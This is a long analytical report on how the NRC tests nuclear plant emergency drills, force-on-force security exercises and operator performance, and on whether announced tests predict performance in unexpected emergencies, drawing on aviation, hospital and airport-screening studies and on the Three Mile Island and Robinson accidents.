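The NRC also tracks emergency drills numerically, through its drill and exercise performance indicator. According to the NRC's *Drill Evaluation* (2002), the indicator covers three activities that matter most for the public: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities and recommending protective action. A separate indicator tracks whether emergency staff take part in drills.

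Each time staff have to do one of these three things in a designated drill, exercise or real event counts as an opportunity, and doing it accurately and on time counts as a success. Under NEI 99-02, the industry guideline that licensees use, the score is the number of successes divided by the number of opportunities over the past eight quarters. The score has long been rated Green at 90 percent or more and White below that.

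A plant might have 120 opportunities in two years, made up of 50 classifications, 58 notifications and 12 protective action recommendations. If staff get three wrong, the score is 117 out of 120, or 97.5 percent. The plant would need 13 failures to turn White, since 12 would leave it at exactly 90 percent. Staff could therefore get all 12 recommendations wrong, do everything else right and stay Green. Recommendations come up less often because they belong to the most severe emergencies, but they also cover whether families should leave.

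The two-year window also makes the indicator slow to respond. Suppose the same plant has 15 opportunities per quarter and a perfect record, and then its staff start getting a third of them wrong. The score falls to 95.8 percent after one quarter and 91.7 percent after two. The indicator turns White after the third quarter, at 87.5 percent, when staff have been failing one task in three for nine months.

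According to the NRC staff's February 2026 paper to the commissioners, every performance indicator worse than Green at an American plant between 2015 and 2024 involved a disturbance in the plant itself. This implies that no plant's drill score left Green in those ten years. Emergency staff may be very good at these tasks, which they practise constantly, or the opportunities may be too easy or too familiar. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, and it is close to useless for ranking plants.

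Inspectors can still learn from individual failures and from changes in the score, even when it stays Green. The NRC tells them to use the failures, along with any adverse trend, to decide which activities to watch in the next exercise. If the example plant normally fails three of its 120 opportunities in a two-year period, chance alone would produce nine or more failures in fewer than one in 200 such periods, assuming that failures are independent. A fall to 92.5 percent, which is still Green, would therefore be a strong sign that something had changed. But the NRC says that it doesn't typically step up its involvement until a score leaves the Green band.

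Some of the most useful evidence may not be in the score. Licensees don't have to count operators' simulator training towards it, and the NRC notes that they may want to collect information on how proficient operators are "as found", before any coaching. That information is much closer than the score to what a regulator would want to know. The score also doesn't measure whether extra staff arrive. The NRC's *Emergency Response Organization Augmentation* (2002) called bringing them in critical to carrying out the emergency plan on time, and listed it among the things that no indicator measured.

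### The 2026 changes

On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) replaced its inspection procedures for emergency preparedness as part of the inspection cuts that the commissioners had approved in March. Its inspectors used to evaluate drills at each plant every year, but now do so every two years, in the year without a full exercise. A resident inspector watches three activities and is allotted five to seven hours in total.

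The NRC ranks the activities inspectors should choose from. Drills that feed the performance indicators come first, other drills that the emergency plan requires come second, and call-out drills come third, followed by training sessions and equipment inventories further down. An inspector who follows this order could go years without watching a call-out drill. Checks on the accuracy of the indicators also move to every two years, as part of a programme review to which the NRC's *Maintenance of Emergency Preparedness* (2026) allots nine to eleven hours.

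NRC staff justified the lower frequency by saying that inspections and operating experience had revealed no significant performance issues in these areas. But a badly performed drill doesn't normally produce a finding if the licensee notices and corrects the problem, so a shortage of findings mainly shows that licensees' critiques matched what the inspectors saw. Even so, the loss of oversight is modest, because NRC inspectors will see every plant's emergency organisation at work in some form each year.

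A larger change may follow from a proposed rule of about 550 pages, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the NRC also issued on 1 July. It would revise the emergency-preparedness regulations along with much else. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reported that the NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 16 July and took comments until 31 August. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that NRC chairman Ho Nieh was aiming for the commissioners to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

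The proposal's emergency preparedness sections do not abolish the exercise held every two years. They would let large existing plants switch to performance-based emergency rules that the NRC wrote in 2023 for small and novel reactors. A new reactor next to an existing plant could share that plant's exercise instead of holding its own before startup.

The proposal would also shrink the zone where authorities plan for immediate evacuation or similar action. The zone now extends about ten miles from a large plant. It would generally extend between two and ten miles, and it could end at the site boundary for reactors that produce less than 300 megawatts of heat. The NRC does not determine whether outside authorities' plans are adequate when the zone ends at the site boundary, so exercises at those sites would presumably involve the authorities much less.

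Drills could become easier to cut. Currently, a licensee that wants to change its emergency plan must evaluate whether the change would make the plan less effective and, if it would, get the NRC's approval first. The NRC would limit this evaluation to the most risk-significant parts of the plan, which it lists as classification, notification, assessment, protective actions, staffing and facilities. Drills and exercises are not on the list, so a licensee could apparently cut back its drills without seeking approval, as long as the plan still met the regulations. NRC inspectors have been limiting their own reviews of plan changes in the same way since 1 July.

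Licensees would also no longer need people from outside the emergency programme to review all of its elements, but a yearly review of how they work with state and local governments would remain. The NRC considers the wider review redundant because its own oversight has developed since it introduced the requirement. That argument is less convincing because the agency made the proposal on the same day it reduced how often it inspects the drills.

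## How does a force-on-force exercise work, and what have the results been?

In a force-on-force exercise, guards face other people who are trying to win, whereas operators in a simulator respond to a computer model and staff in an emergency drill follow a script. Because the opponents react, the exercise is harder to rehearse for, but its result is also harder to judge. The industry and its critics have argued for decades over whether the exercises favour the guards or their opponents.

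The NRC holds these exercises at each plant every three years. The description below covers inspections as the NRC ran them in 2025. The agency has since cut the number of exercises it runs per inspection from two to one, and after 2028 it plans only to observe a licensee-led exercise (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

### What the guards must defeat, and what they must protect

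The design-basis threat is the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. Its details are secret, but the NRC publishes a general description. The threat includes several dedicated, well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider who knows the plant, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It also includes vehicle bombs and attacks from the water.

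Terrorists could mount a worse attack than this. It leaves out attacks from the air, and a 1967 rule excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC's predecessors had in mind a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant. The NRC argues that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to defend against every threat.

The NRC has to judge what threat a plant's guards can reasonably be expected to defend against, and the industry has had a say in that judgement. When the NRC raised the threat that plants must defend against in 2003, its analysts dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed their minds after further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. The commissioners then rejected two more weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use. GAO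 found the process generally logical but noted that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private force can reasonably defend against.

The guards protect target sets inside the plant. The NRC defines a target set as the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose joint loss would probably cause significant core damage or drain water from the spent fuel pool, "barring extraordinary actions" by the operators. For example, a target set might consist of two pumps and one operator action, opening a valve to bring in water from another source. The attackers would have to disable both pumps and prevent the operator from opening the valve, because any one of the three should be enough to keep the fuel covered.

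Attackers can defeat the operator action without damaging any equipment, by preventing the operator from carrying it out. If the guards protect only that part of the target set, the operator still has to open the valve, and the outcome categories for these exercises do not grade whether that happens. A job performance measure might test the same action, but not during an attack. Emergency drills with armed-attack scenarios come closest to testing the guards and the operator together.

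### From the site tour to the mock attack

NRC inspectors visit the plant for two separate weeks. In the first, they tour the site and study the licensee's protective strategy, including how many guards it uses and where. They also hold tabletop drills, in which participants use a mock-up of the plant to work through a series of attacks and discuss how police and emergency officials would respond. Operations specialists take part alongside the security specialists, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*.

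The inspectors then write attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses in that plant's defences, with advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. At the end of the week, they give the scenarios to a mock adversary force, which plans the attack in detail and rehearses it.

Once the inspectors have approved this plan, they give it to the licensee, according to a background paper that the NRC staff wrote for the commissioners in February 2026. The licensee needs it to prepare the controllers, who supervise the exercise, and to arrange the simulations. The gap between the site visits is two weeks and will increase to three in 2027. During this time the licensee can object that a scenario is unrealistic, lacks detail or goes beyond the design-basis threat. So some of the licensee's staff know the attack plan well before the exercise, and the test depends on their keeping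 it from the guards.

The industry also supplies the attackers, who belong to two mock adversary forces. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. The NRC sets standards for the attackers' fitness, tactics and weapons handling, and requires a clear separation between them and the plant's guards, according to its 2019 fact sheet, *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. NRC inspectors and the military advisers oversee both teams.

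The mock attacks take place in the second week on site. The licensee provides two guard forces, one to keep protecting the plant and another to take part in the exercise. Both sides carry weapons modified to fire only blanks and bursts of laser light, and they wear sensors that indicate hits (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The attackers try to reach the equipment in a target set and simulate destroying it, and the defenders try to stop them.

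The licensee then critiques its own performance, as it does after an emergency exercise, and the inspectors evaluate both the exercise and the critique. If they find a significant weakness, the licensee may have to put temporary measures in place while it works on a permanent fix. The NRC nominally budgeted 393 hours for the whole inspection, about four times what it spent on a biennial review of operator requalification.

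### How the NRC judges the result

The NRC has used four outcomes:

- **Effective:** the guards carry out their strategy and protect the target set.
- **Marginal:** the attackers simulate destroying part of the target set, but the guards prevent the loss of the whole.
- **Ineffective:** the guards fail to carry out the strategy effectively, and the attackers simulate destroying or disabling the entire target set.
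- **Indeterminate:** something distorted the exercise so badly that the inspectors can't determine the outcome.

The description of an ineffective exercise comes partly from the NRC's background paper, which is more concrete than the agency's reports to Congress. The paper lists three outcomes and leaves out "marginal", so the boundaries between categories may not be entirely settled.

An exercise can be indeterminate because the controllers made serious mistakes, or because the guards stopped the attackers with practices that the plant's strategy did not anticipate or that conflicted with their training. The NRC wants to know whether the strategy works, and a different team might not improvise in the same way.

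An ineffective exercise results in a Green finding, the least serious grade, even though the mock attackers have simulated losses that would probably lead to fuel damage. The licensee must correct the problem, but the finding itself does not lead to extra inspections.

### The 1990s programme

The NRC began regular force-on-force tests in 1991, under the name Operational Safeguards Response Evaluations. No law or regulation required them, but licensees agreed to take part. Each plant had one about every eight years.

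Guards at many plants failed to stop the mock attackers. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations up to September 2001 and found that in 29 of them (36 percent), guards failed to defeat the attackers in at least one exercise. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), by Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 (47 percent) could not stop the attackers from achieving their aim. The two counts probably use different definitions of failure, although they could use the same one if only two of the last 23 evaluations included a failure.

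These failures occurred in a fairly easy test. The attackers were often off-duty guards or plant managers with no training in offensive tactics, and some had an interest in seeing the plant do well. Most carried rubber guns, so controllers had to judge who had shot whom. In one exercise, the controllers reported that they couldn't tell when anyone had "fired".

The NRC also never tested the full design-basis threat. The official in charge of the programme explained to GAO that attackers using every capability would have won too often, and that the programme might then have been eliminated.

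NRC managers nevertheless cancelled the evaluations in the summer of 1998. Lyman attributes this to pressure from an industry embarrassed by the results, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) described it as part of a cost-cutting reorganisation. The programme's leader, David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL, filed a formal dissent, which other staff members endorsed. After the story reached the press in November, the NRC said it was misleading to report that it had eliminated its only such test, because other inspections continued. On 10 November its chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, ordered the staff to reinstate the programme at once, starting with the 11 plants that had never had an evaluation (NRC, 1998).

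### The relaunch and the 2005 law

The NRC suspended the exercises after the September 2001 attacks and redesigned them. It held tabletop exercises at seven plants in the second half of 2002, according to a 2003 NRC letter, and then ran a pilot programme with live exercises. The full programme restarted in November 2004, just after the deadline for plants to be ready for the tougher design-basis threat. Under the new programme, the NRC tested each plant every three years, using laser equipment, trained attackers and typically three mock attacks per inspection.

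When GAO criticised the old programme in 2003, the NRC replied that the review was "of a historical nature" and that it ignored these changes. GAO answered that there was not yet a new programme to review. By 2006, GAO agreed that the NRC had made significant improvements.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made the exercises compulsory. It requires the NRC to evaluate security at least once every three years, including through force-on-force exercises that simulate the design-basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The agency must also mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) quotes the provision, which limited the changes its staff could propose to the programme.

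In the first years of the new programme, GAO staff watched three mock attacks at a plant whose defences looked impressive. Some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area each time, and in two of the attacks they reached their targets. Nobody could be sure that the attackers had won, because the laser equipment had not worked properly and some controllers were plant employees who had volunteered with no security background. The NRC decided to hold another inspection. The licensee told GAO that it spent $37 million on security in the next six months, and its guards then defended the plant adequately.

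GAO considered the plant's ability to defend itself "at best questionable" at the time of the first inspection. The plant's security measures were similar to those at other plants GAO visited, so a walk around the site would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Recent results

In 2025 the NRC ran 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium for fuel. Each should have included two exercises, but three exercises were cancelled, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in federal funding. The 2024 figures, which also include one fuel factory, come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for that year.

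| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 34 | 30 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Ineffective | 0 | 2 |
| Indeterminate | 4 | 0 |
| Total held | 38 | 33 |
| Cancelled | 0 | 3 |

Over the two years, 64 of 71 exercises (90 percent) were effective. The yearly number of ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 was 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2, for a total of eight. The rise from none in 2024 to two in 2025 means little, since such small numbers vary by chance.

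Lyman says that about 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. The lower end of that range fits the NRC's counts better. If the NRC held about 18 inspections a year for eight years, and each ineffective exercise happened at a different site, about one site in 18 failed, or between 5 and 6 percent. The rate per exercise is roughly half that, because most inspections included two exercises and a plant that lost only one still counts as failed.

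Guards and their defences have very probably improved a great deal since the 1990s. Even if Lyman's range is right, guards now fail far less often than the 36 percent of that decade. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer chances to lose, since the NRC cut the number of exercises per inspection from three to two in 2014. But if guards lose 3 percent of exercises, a third exercise would raise the share of inspections with a loss only from about 6 to 9 percent. The mock attackers were also better trained and better equipped than those of the 1990s.

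The NRC staff agree that the exercises reveal fewer weaknesses than they used to. But they say that even after two decades of tests, the exercises still reveal some that inspectors could not readily have found in security plans or other documents. The exercises have also helped inspectors notice how guards could move and identify targets better to avoid shooting each other.

In an earlier set of mock attacks, guards won 64 and lost one. In *Nuclear inSecurity*, the Union of Concerned Scientists saw merit in both the optimistic reading, that security was robust, and the pessimistic one, that a plant had failed even though its owner knew the date and time more than a month ahead. Which reading is more convincing depends on how realistic the exercises are.

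### Do the exercises favour the guards?

Critics object first to the advance notice that plants receive. The NRC gives it for safety and because the licensee needs time to organise two guard forces. Plants got up to 12 months' notice in the 1990s and 8 to 12 weeks when GAO reviewed the relaunched programme. Guards may also be able to guess the hour of the attack, because in the inspections GAO watched, the NRC kept to the same timetable for day and night attacks, and the attackers typically moved soon after the agreed period began. NRC officials said that attackers sometimes wait longer to keep the guards uncertain.

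The 1990s results suggest that advance notice can make a large difference to the outcome. Of the 45 plants that prepared by strengthening their defences or training beyond what their security plans required, 22 percent lost at least one exercise, compared with 54 percent of the 35 that relied on their normal plans. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The plants chose whether to prepare, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is the best direct evidence on either side of the dispute. It applies less well to today's exercises because in November 2000 the NRC stopped plants from adding guards or barriers for the test.

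Safety rules can also give the guards clues. Before each exercise, staff walk the route to check for hazards. During one of these checks, GAO saw an employee make gestures that could have revealed that evening's targets to the guards. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position inside the protected area before the exercise started. The NRC revised its procedures for the safety checks. It is not known whether any guard used these clues or whether they affected a result.

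The limits on the threat are harder to dispute because they are part of the exercises' design. Mock attackers may not exceed the design-basis threat, and they may not use all of it either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC's Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants are Again under Attack* objects that the exercises strictly limited how much an insider could help plan the attack. *The Industry's War of Attrition on Force-on-Force Inspections* argues more broadly that detailed rules make it hard for inspectors to use tactics a plant does not expect, and that this suits licensees because they hate to lose.

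In February 2026 the NRC staff told the commissioners that they planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring method that caps how many features of the design-basis threat a scenario may combine, and to stop acting out certain tactics that are hard to simulate. The staff expect the cap to keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for private guards, and they intend to examine the omitted tactics through other inspections. They acknowledged that people might get the impression that the exercises don't test the full threat, which would be true of any single exercise that reaches the cap.

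### Or do they favour the attackers?

The industry's complaint is that guards sometimes lose to things that could not happen in a real attack. An attacker may get through a narrow opening in a security boundary only because the controllers have simulated the difficult part. A time-out may stop the action just as the guards are gaining the upper hand, and let the attackers regroup. (Both examples are hypothetical, since the NRC keeps the details of real exercises secret.)

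The NRC has taken this complaint seriously for years. In 2014, according to NRC records, two commissioners asked for a review covering whether the number of time-outs significantly affected realism and whether the guidance on "unattended openings" was realistic. The commissioners later approved a working group to bring the mock attackers' tactics closer to what is known of real attacks, as the NRC recorded that December. The staff also committed to working with the industry to reduce the number of extensive simulations, according to a 2016 NRC update. In 2026, the staff agreed that some tactics had created "unfair engagement" conditions.

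Other features of the exercises help the attackers. They plan with scenarios from inspectors who have just spent a week studying the plant's weak points. A real group would have to learn those weak points from its insider or by watching the site, and might be caught doing so. The guards fight without the police, because the exercises simulate calls for outside help but don't directly test the response. And when guards win by improvising, they may get an indeterminate result instead of a pass.

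Both sides have identified real distortions, but the one the industry complains about could explain only a few of the results. The guards won 64 of the 71 exercises in 2024 and 2025, and four of the other seven were indeterminate. Even if unfair simulations had caused all seven, they would have changed only about one result in ten. Distortions that favour the guards could have affected any of the 64 wins, and the published figures don't show how many.

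The industry can reasonably reply that licensees build their defences to pass the test, so an unfair advantage for the attackers may show up as extra spending on guards and barriers rather than as failed exercises. One plant, for example, spent $37 million between inspections. This supports the view that the exercises are too expensive, but it gives no reason to doubt that the guards who passed would do well against the attack they faced.

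An exercise ends when the guards stop the attack, so if they stop it at the outer defences, the exercise doesn't test the inner ones. The Nuclear Energy Institute told GAO that the exercises would be more valuable if the attackers could go on to challenge each layer in turn. NRC officials thought the idea worth considering but said they would first have to work out how to do it. Twenty years later, the NRC staff still listed early endings and narrow lines of attack among the weaknesses of relying on a single exercise. The commissioners chose a single exercise even though the staff had recommended keeping two.

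The staff also recommended dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective", and no longer treating a lost exercise as a finding in itself. They argued that simulations and time-outs can skew performance, and that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. In April 2026 the commissioners approved describing outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses, according to the NRC's record of the decision. This may well lead to more honest critiques. But simulations and time-outs can also skew results in a plant's favour, so the staff's argument is as much a reason to doubt passes as failures. The staff expect to stop formally judging outcomes in the annual report to Congress, so the yearly count of ineffective exercises will probably end.

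## Do test results match performance that nobody prepared for?

Operators, emergency staff and guards nearly always know when their tests will take place. A real fire or attack comes without notice, often in a form nobody has rehearsed. A pass is therefore useful to a regulator only if people who do well in an expected test also cope reasonably well with an unexpected emergency.

Researchers have checked this in aviation and hospitals by comparing how people perform with and without warning. For nuclear plants, some of the best evidence comes from accidents, because investigators later examined how the plants had trained their operators.

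### The same emergency, with and without warning

Airline pilots are probably the closest comparison to control room operators, because both hold licences, follow written emergency procedures and take regular checks in simulators that replicate their workplace. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in such a simulator and gave them emergencies in the form airlines use for training. All 18 responded correctly to each one. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), the publisher's summary of the 2013 study.

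The first set of results alone would have given an examiner no reason to worry about these pilots. Geven's explanation was that standard drills don't let pilots practise recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. A test that presents the textbook version checks whether a pilot can carry out the response once the problem is obvious.

The study leaves some doubt about what caused the errors, because an unfamiliar emergency is usually also unexpected. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team had not reported checking whether the pilots were surprised. To isolate the effect of surprise, Landman's team had 20 airline pilots face the same emergency twice.

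The emergency was an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down. All 20 pilots heard a briefing on the procedure and practised it in the simulator, repeating the last exercise until they could push down quickly and firmly enough. For one of the two tests, the researchers told the pilot that a stall would come when he crossed a landmark. For the other, they pretended the session had moved on to a study of spatial disorientation, asked him to rate how sick he felt on a scale placed low in the cockpit, and started the stall while he was looking away from his instruments. The order of the tests varied between pilots.

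| Step in the recovery | Correct when expecting the stall | Correct when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose enough and avoid stalling again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen of the 20 pilots followed the procedure worse when surprised, and none followed it better. If surprise made no difference, all 14 changes would be for the worse only about once in 16,000 times. The pilots also took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, though some of that delay must come from looking away. All 20 recovered from both stalls without losing a dangerous amount of height, so surprise harmed their technique more than the outcome.

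Even when the pilots knew the stall was coming, only half of them or fewer got the last two steps of the procedure right. Landman and colleagues accept that pilots trained to full proficiency might cope better with a surprise. That matters for control rooms because operators train on their plant's emergency procedures for as long as they hold a licence.

A larger group, of 45 airline pilots, did no better in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, by Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues. The researchers briefed the pilots on the stall procedure, then had them fly an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington, supposedly for familiarisation. The pilots expected to break off the landing at 480 feet. At 2,100 feet the researchers added a 74-knot tailwind, which stalled the aircraft within seconds. Only ten pilots followed the whole procedure, and 19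 kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. One pilot repeated "get the nose down, get the nose down" without doing it, and said afterwards that he had known what to do but could not make himself do it.

After practice, the average pilot in the same group reached the highest performance standard on stalls announced in advance. The large difference between the two results may reflect the practice as well as the lack of surprise. Many pilots had also failed their first practice run, when they knew exactly what was coming. Schroeder and colleagues did not test an expected stall before the training, so the study cannot show how much of the poor result came from surprise and how much from a procedure that was still new to the pilots.

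These findings apply only partly to control rooms. Two extra seconds can matter in a stall close to the ground, whereas reactor operators usually have minutes. Landman's pilots flew alone, while members of a control room crew can correct each other. Emergency procedures at nuclear plants also start from symptoms such as pressure and water level, so a crew can often begin the right response before anyone knows what failed.

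The finding most likely to carry over is that people miss steps they know, or do them out of order, when the situation differs from the one they expected. A requalification exam only partly tests for this. The crew doesn't know which equipment will fail, and the alternate-path tasks make operators depart from the usual method. But everyone in the simulator knows that something will go wrong within the hour, whereas operators on an ordinary night shift may have gone months without a serious alarm.

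Later simulator research found that pilots who had trained on varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with unexpected ones than pilots whose training was predictable. If the same is true of operators, an unpredictable exam would be better practice as well as a better test.

### Unannounced inspections in hospitals

A randomised trial in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals found no detectable difference between the results of unannounced and announced surveys (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*). In each hospital, a doctor and a nurse spent two days checking performance against 113 indicators from the national accreditation standards.

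The researchers gave every hospital the date of a meeting with the surveyors, and the managers assumed the inspection would take place in the two days before the meeting. It did at 11 hospitals, but at the other 12 the surveyors arrived about three months early.

Hospitals fully met the standards in 96.5 percent of the measurements when they expected the surveyors and 96.0 percent when they did not. After adjustment, the unannounced hospitals did 0.6 percentage points worse, with a 95 percent interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better. The difference was not significant, either overall or on six standards critical for patient safety.

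With 16,202 measurements, the trial rules out the gap of five percentage points that the researchers designed it to detect, but not a smaller effect that might still matter. The announced hospitals fell short in 3.5 percent of measurements, and the interval allows a rate of up to about 6 percent for the unannounced ones. The result is therefore consistent with surprise inspections revealing around 70 percent more problems.

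The trial's main weakness is that little depended on its results. The researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or use them for accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues say they could not confirm rumours that some hospitals had deliberately done nothing. If the hospitals given notice did not prepare, the trial compared two unprepared groups and provides little evidence about a licensee that faces a finding if its staff perform badly.

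An earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues describe as the only previous empirical comparison, suggested instead that more organisations would miss the accreditation threshold if surveyors came at short notice. Australia has since made short-notice assessments compulsory for all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for a new study of the policy. In the United States, the main accreditation body stopped announcing its visits in 2006. Staff still know when surveyors are in the building, and AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, notes that hospitals now often train staff in "survey readiness". An unannounced visit can therefore remove weeks of preparation without showing how staff behave when they think nobody is watching.

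The Danish result probably applies best to the parts of nuclear oversight that resemble a hospital survey. An NRC inspector who checks duty rosters, training records or respirator qualifications is looking at arrangements that a licensee built up over months. With a few weeks' notice, the licensee could tidy the records but not train a new emergency team. The pilots are a better guide to simulator exams and mock attacks, because people can rehearse for these tests and the result depends on what they do within minutes.

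### Covert tests of airport screeners

Government investigators in the United States have also tried to carry mock weapons past airport screeners who did not know they were being tested. John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate that his office had run eight such audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004 (Roth 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*).

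In 2017 screeners missed the items in roughly 80 percent of tests, according to an ABC News source quoted in Fortune (2017). The trade publication IFSEC Global reported a 95 percent failure rate for a similar investigation two years earlier. The official figures are secret. In its public summary, the inspector general's office confirmed only that it had found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures (DHS OIG, 2017).

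After tests at eight airports, Roth described "layers of security simply missing," The Washington Times (2015) reported. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was apparently not shocked. Its own covert tests had shown similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. But GAO's *Aviation Security* noted that the TSA also found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015, so the agreement between the two sets of tests may be less reassuring than it seems.

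These numbers show that a trained, fully staffed workforce can be on duty and still miss most of what it is there to catch. They don't measure how much of the failure came from surprise, because the investigators did not run the same tests on screeners who knew about them. If a scanner can't detect a mock explosive, warning the screener about the test will not help.

A regulator could learn a good deal from covert tests of the guards who search people and vehicles at a plant's gates, but such tests transfer poorly to the control room. Nobody can secretly cause a fault in a working reactor to see whether the operators notice, so a surprise test would have to take place in the simulator, and the crew would know on entering that it was a test. It is therefore hardest to examine how well operators notice one abnormal reading after a long uneventful period, which is the part of their job that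 most resembles screening.

### Three Mile Island and Robinson

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that "inappropriate operator action" had been the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. According to an article published by the American Institute of Physics, the commission also blamed deficient training, unclear procedures and the failure of organisations to learn from earlier events.

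The operators' test records had shown no sign of trouble. The commission found that the plant's candidates for operator licences had scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing exams and operating tests. The training programme also met the NRC's standards, but the commission said that those standards allowed shallow training and that the programme put too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety.

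So a plant could score above average on a test that missed what mattered. If the training and the exam leave out the same subject, every plant can pass, and their ranking shows only whose operators best learned the material that was included. This doesn't prove that high scores are worthless, because the commission compared averages for licence candidates, and the operators on shift that morning may have scored differently. Exams have also changed a great deal since 1979, when NRC examiners did little beyond the initial licensing exam. Operators now also take an annual operating test.

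The accident at H. B. Robinson in South Carolina happened under the modern system. The plant belonged to Carolina Power and Light, which also ran Brunswick. On the evening of 28 March 2010, a high-voltage cable failed and caught fire, a breaker that should have isolated it did not open, and the reactor shut down automatically. The NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010) found no measurable release of radiation, but it also found that the operators had made the event considerably worse.

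After the shutdown, steam kept flowing out of the system and cooled the reactor much more than normal. The operators did not recognise how far the temperature and pressure were falling, and the drop set off the emergency injection system. The cooldown ended without operator action, when an unexpected loss of power to some instruments caused the main steam valves to close.

Meanwhile, another valve had closed, cutting off part of the cooling for the seals on the reactor's main pumps. Reactor water can leak out if those seals fail. The operators took 39 minutes to notice the closed valve, though they reopened it before the seals lost their other source of cooling. About four hours after the first fire, operators tried to reset a protective relay without checking that the original fault was gone. This sent power back into damaged equipment and started a second fire.

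In one of these errors, the operators did not expect the valve to close, in part because the simulator did not reproduce that behaviour, so no simulator exam could have prepared them for it. The NRC later gave the plant a White finding for failing to design and carry out adequate training on the pump seals, according to Eurasia Review's *Oversight At South Carolina Nuclear Plant Increased By NRC*.

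The NRC's *Operating Experience Smart Sample (OpESS) FY 2010-02* (2010), written for inspectors elsewhere, listed what had made the evening difficult. The control room had the minimum number of staff. A crew member who normally worked the controls was filling a senior operator's position, while a senior operator was working the controls. The crew's technical adviser had been on shift for about a month. A fire procedure kept one operator from monitoring the plant, and an experienced senior operator who might have helped was outside leading the fire brigade. The crew had never trained for a fire combined with the loss of several electrical supplies.

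The crew met the minimum staffing level but still had too few people free to watch the reactor. The crew members' unusual positions matter just as much for what an exam can show. Under the NRC's requalification rules, a "crew" is any group that the licensee evaluates together in the simulator. The people on duty on a given night may be a different group working in different positions, in which case their crew results describe a different team from the one running the plant.

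The NRC judged the event harder in some respects than most scenarios a licensee would probably write. It also explained why the hardest scenarios tend to be missing. Some take too much simulator time, and some are difficult to model, such as evacuating the control room and running the plant from elsewhere. Others, including long failures of major support systems, may not give evaluators a good way to assess decisions. The last reason is worrying because it comes from the exam's own standards. An examiner needs a clear cue and a measurable response, so an emergency with confusing cues and several defensible responses makes a poor test item, though it may need the most practice.

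Inspectors were to look for training on such complex events, but the NRC reminded them that it sets no requirements for the amount or content of simulator training in a requalification programme. The NRC's suggestions included minimum staffing, people in unfamiliar roles, and tasks that require operators to take manual control of automatic functions.

Both accidents show that operators can pass the regulator's tests and still perform badly, but they can't show how often this happens. Investigators write long reports on crews that make an accident worse, but not on average crews that deal with a broken pump. For example, the evidence that Brunswick's operators handled a real shutdown well after their retraining is a short passage in a routine review.

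### Would a higher score mean fewer errors?

The most useful evidence would compare many operators' exam scores with the errors they later made at the controls. But operators who fail come off shift until they have retrained and passed, so the study would mostly compare good scores with slightly better ones. Researchers might find almost no relationship between scores and errors even if the exam were excellent at keeping dangerous operators out of the control room.

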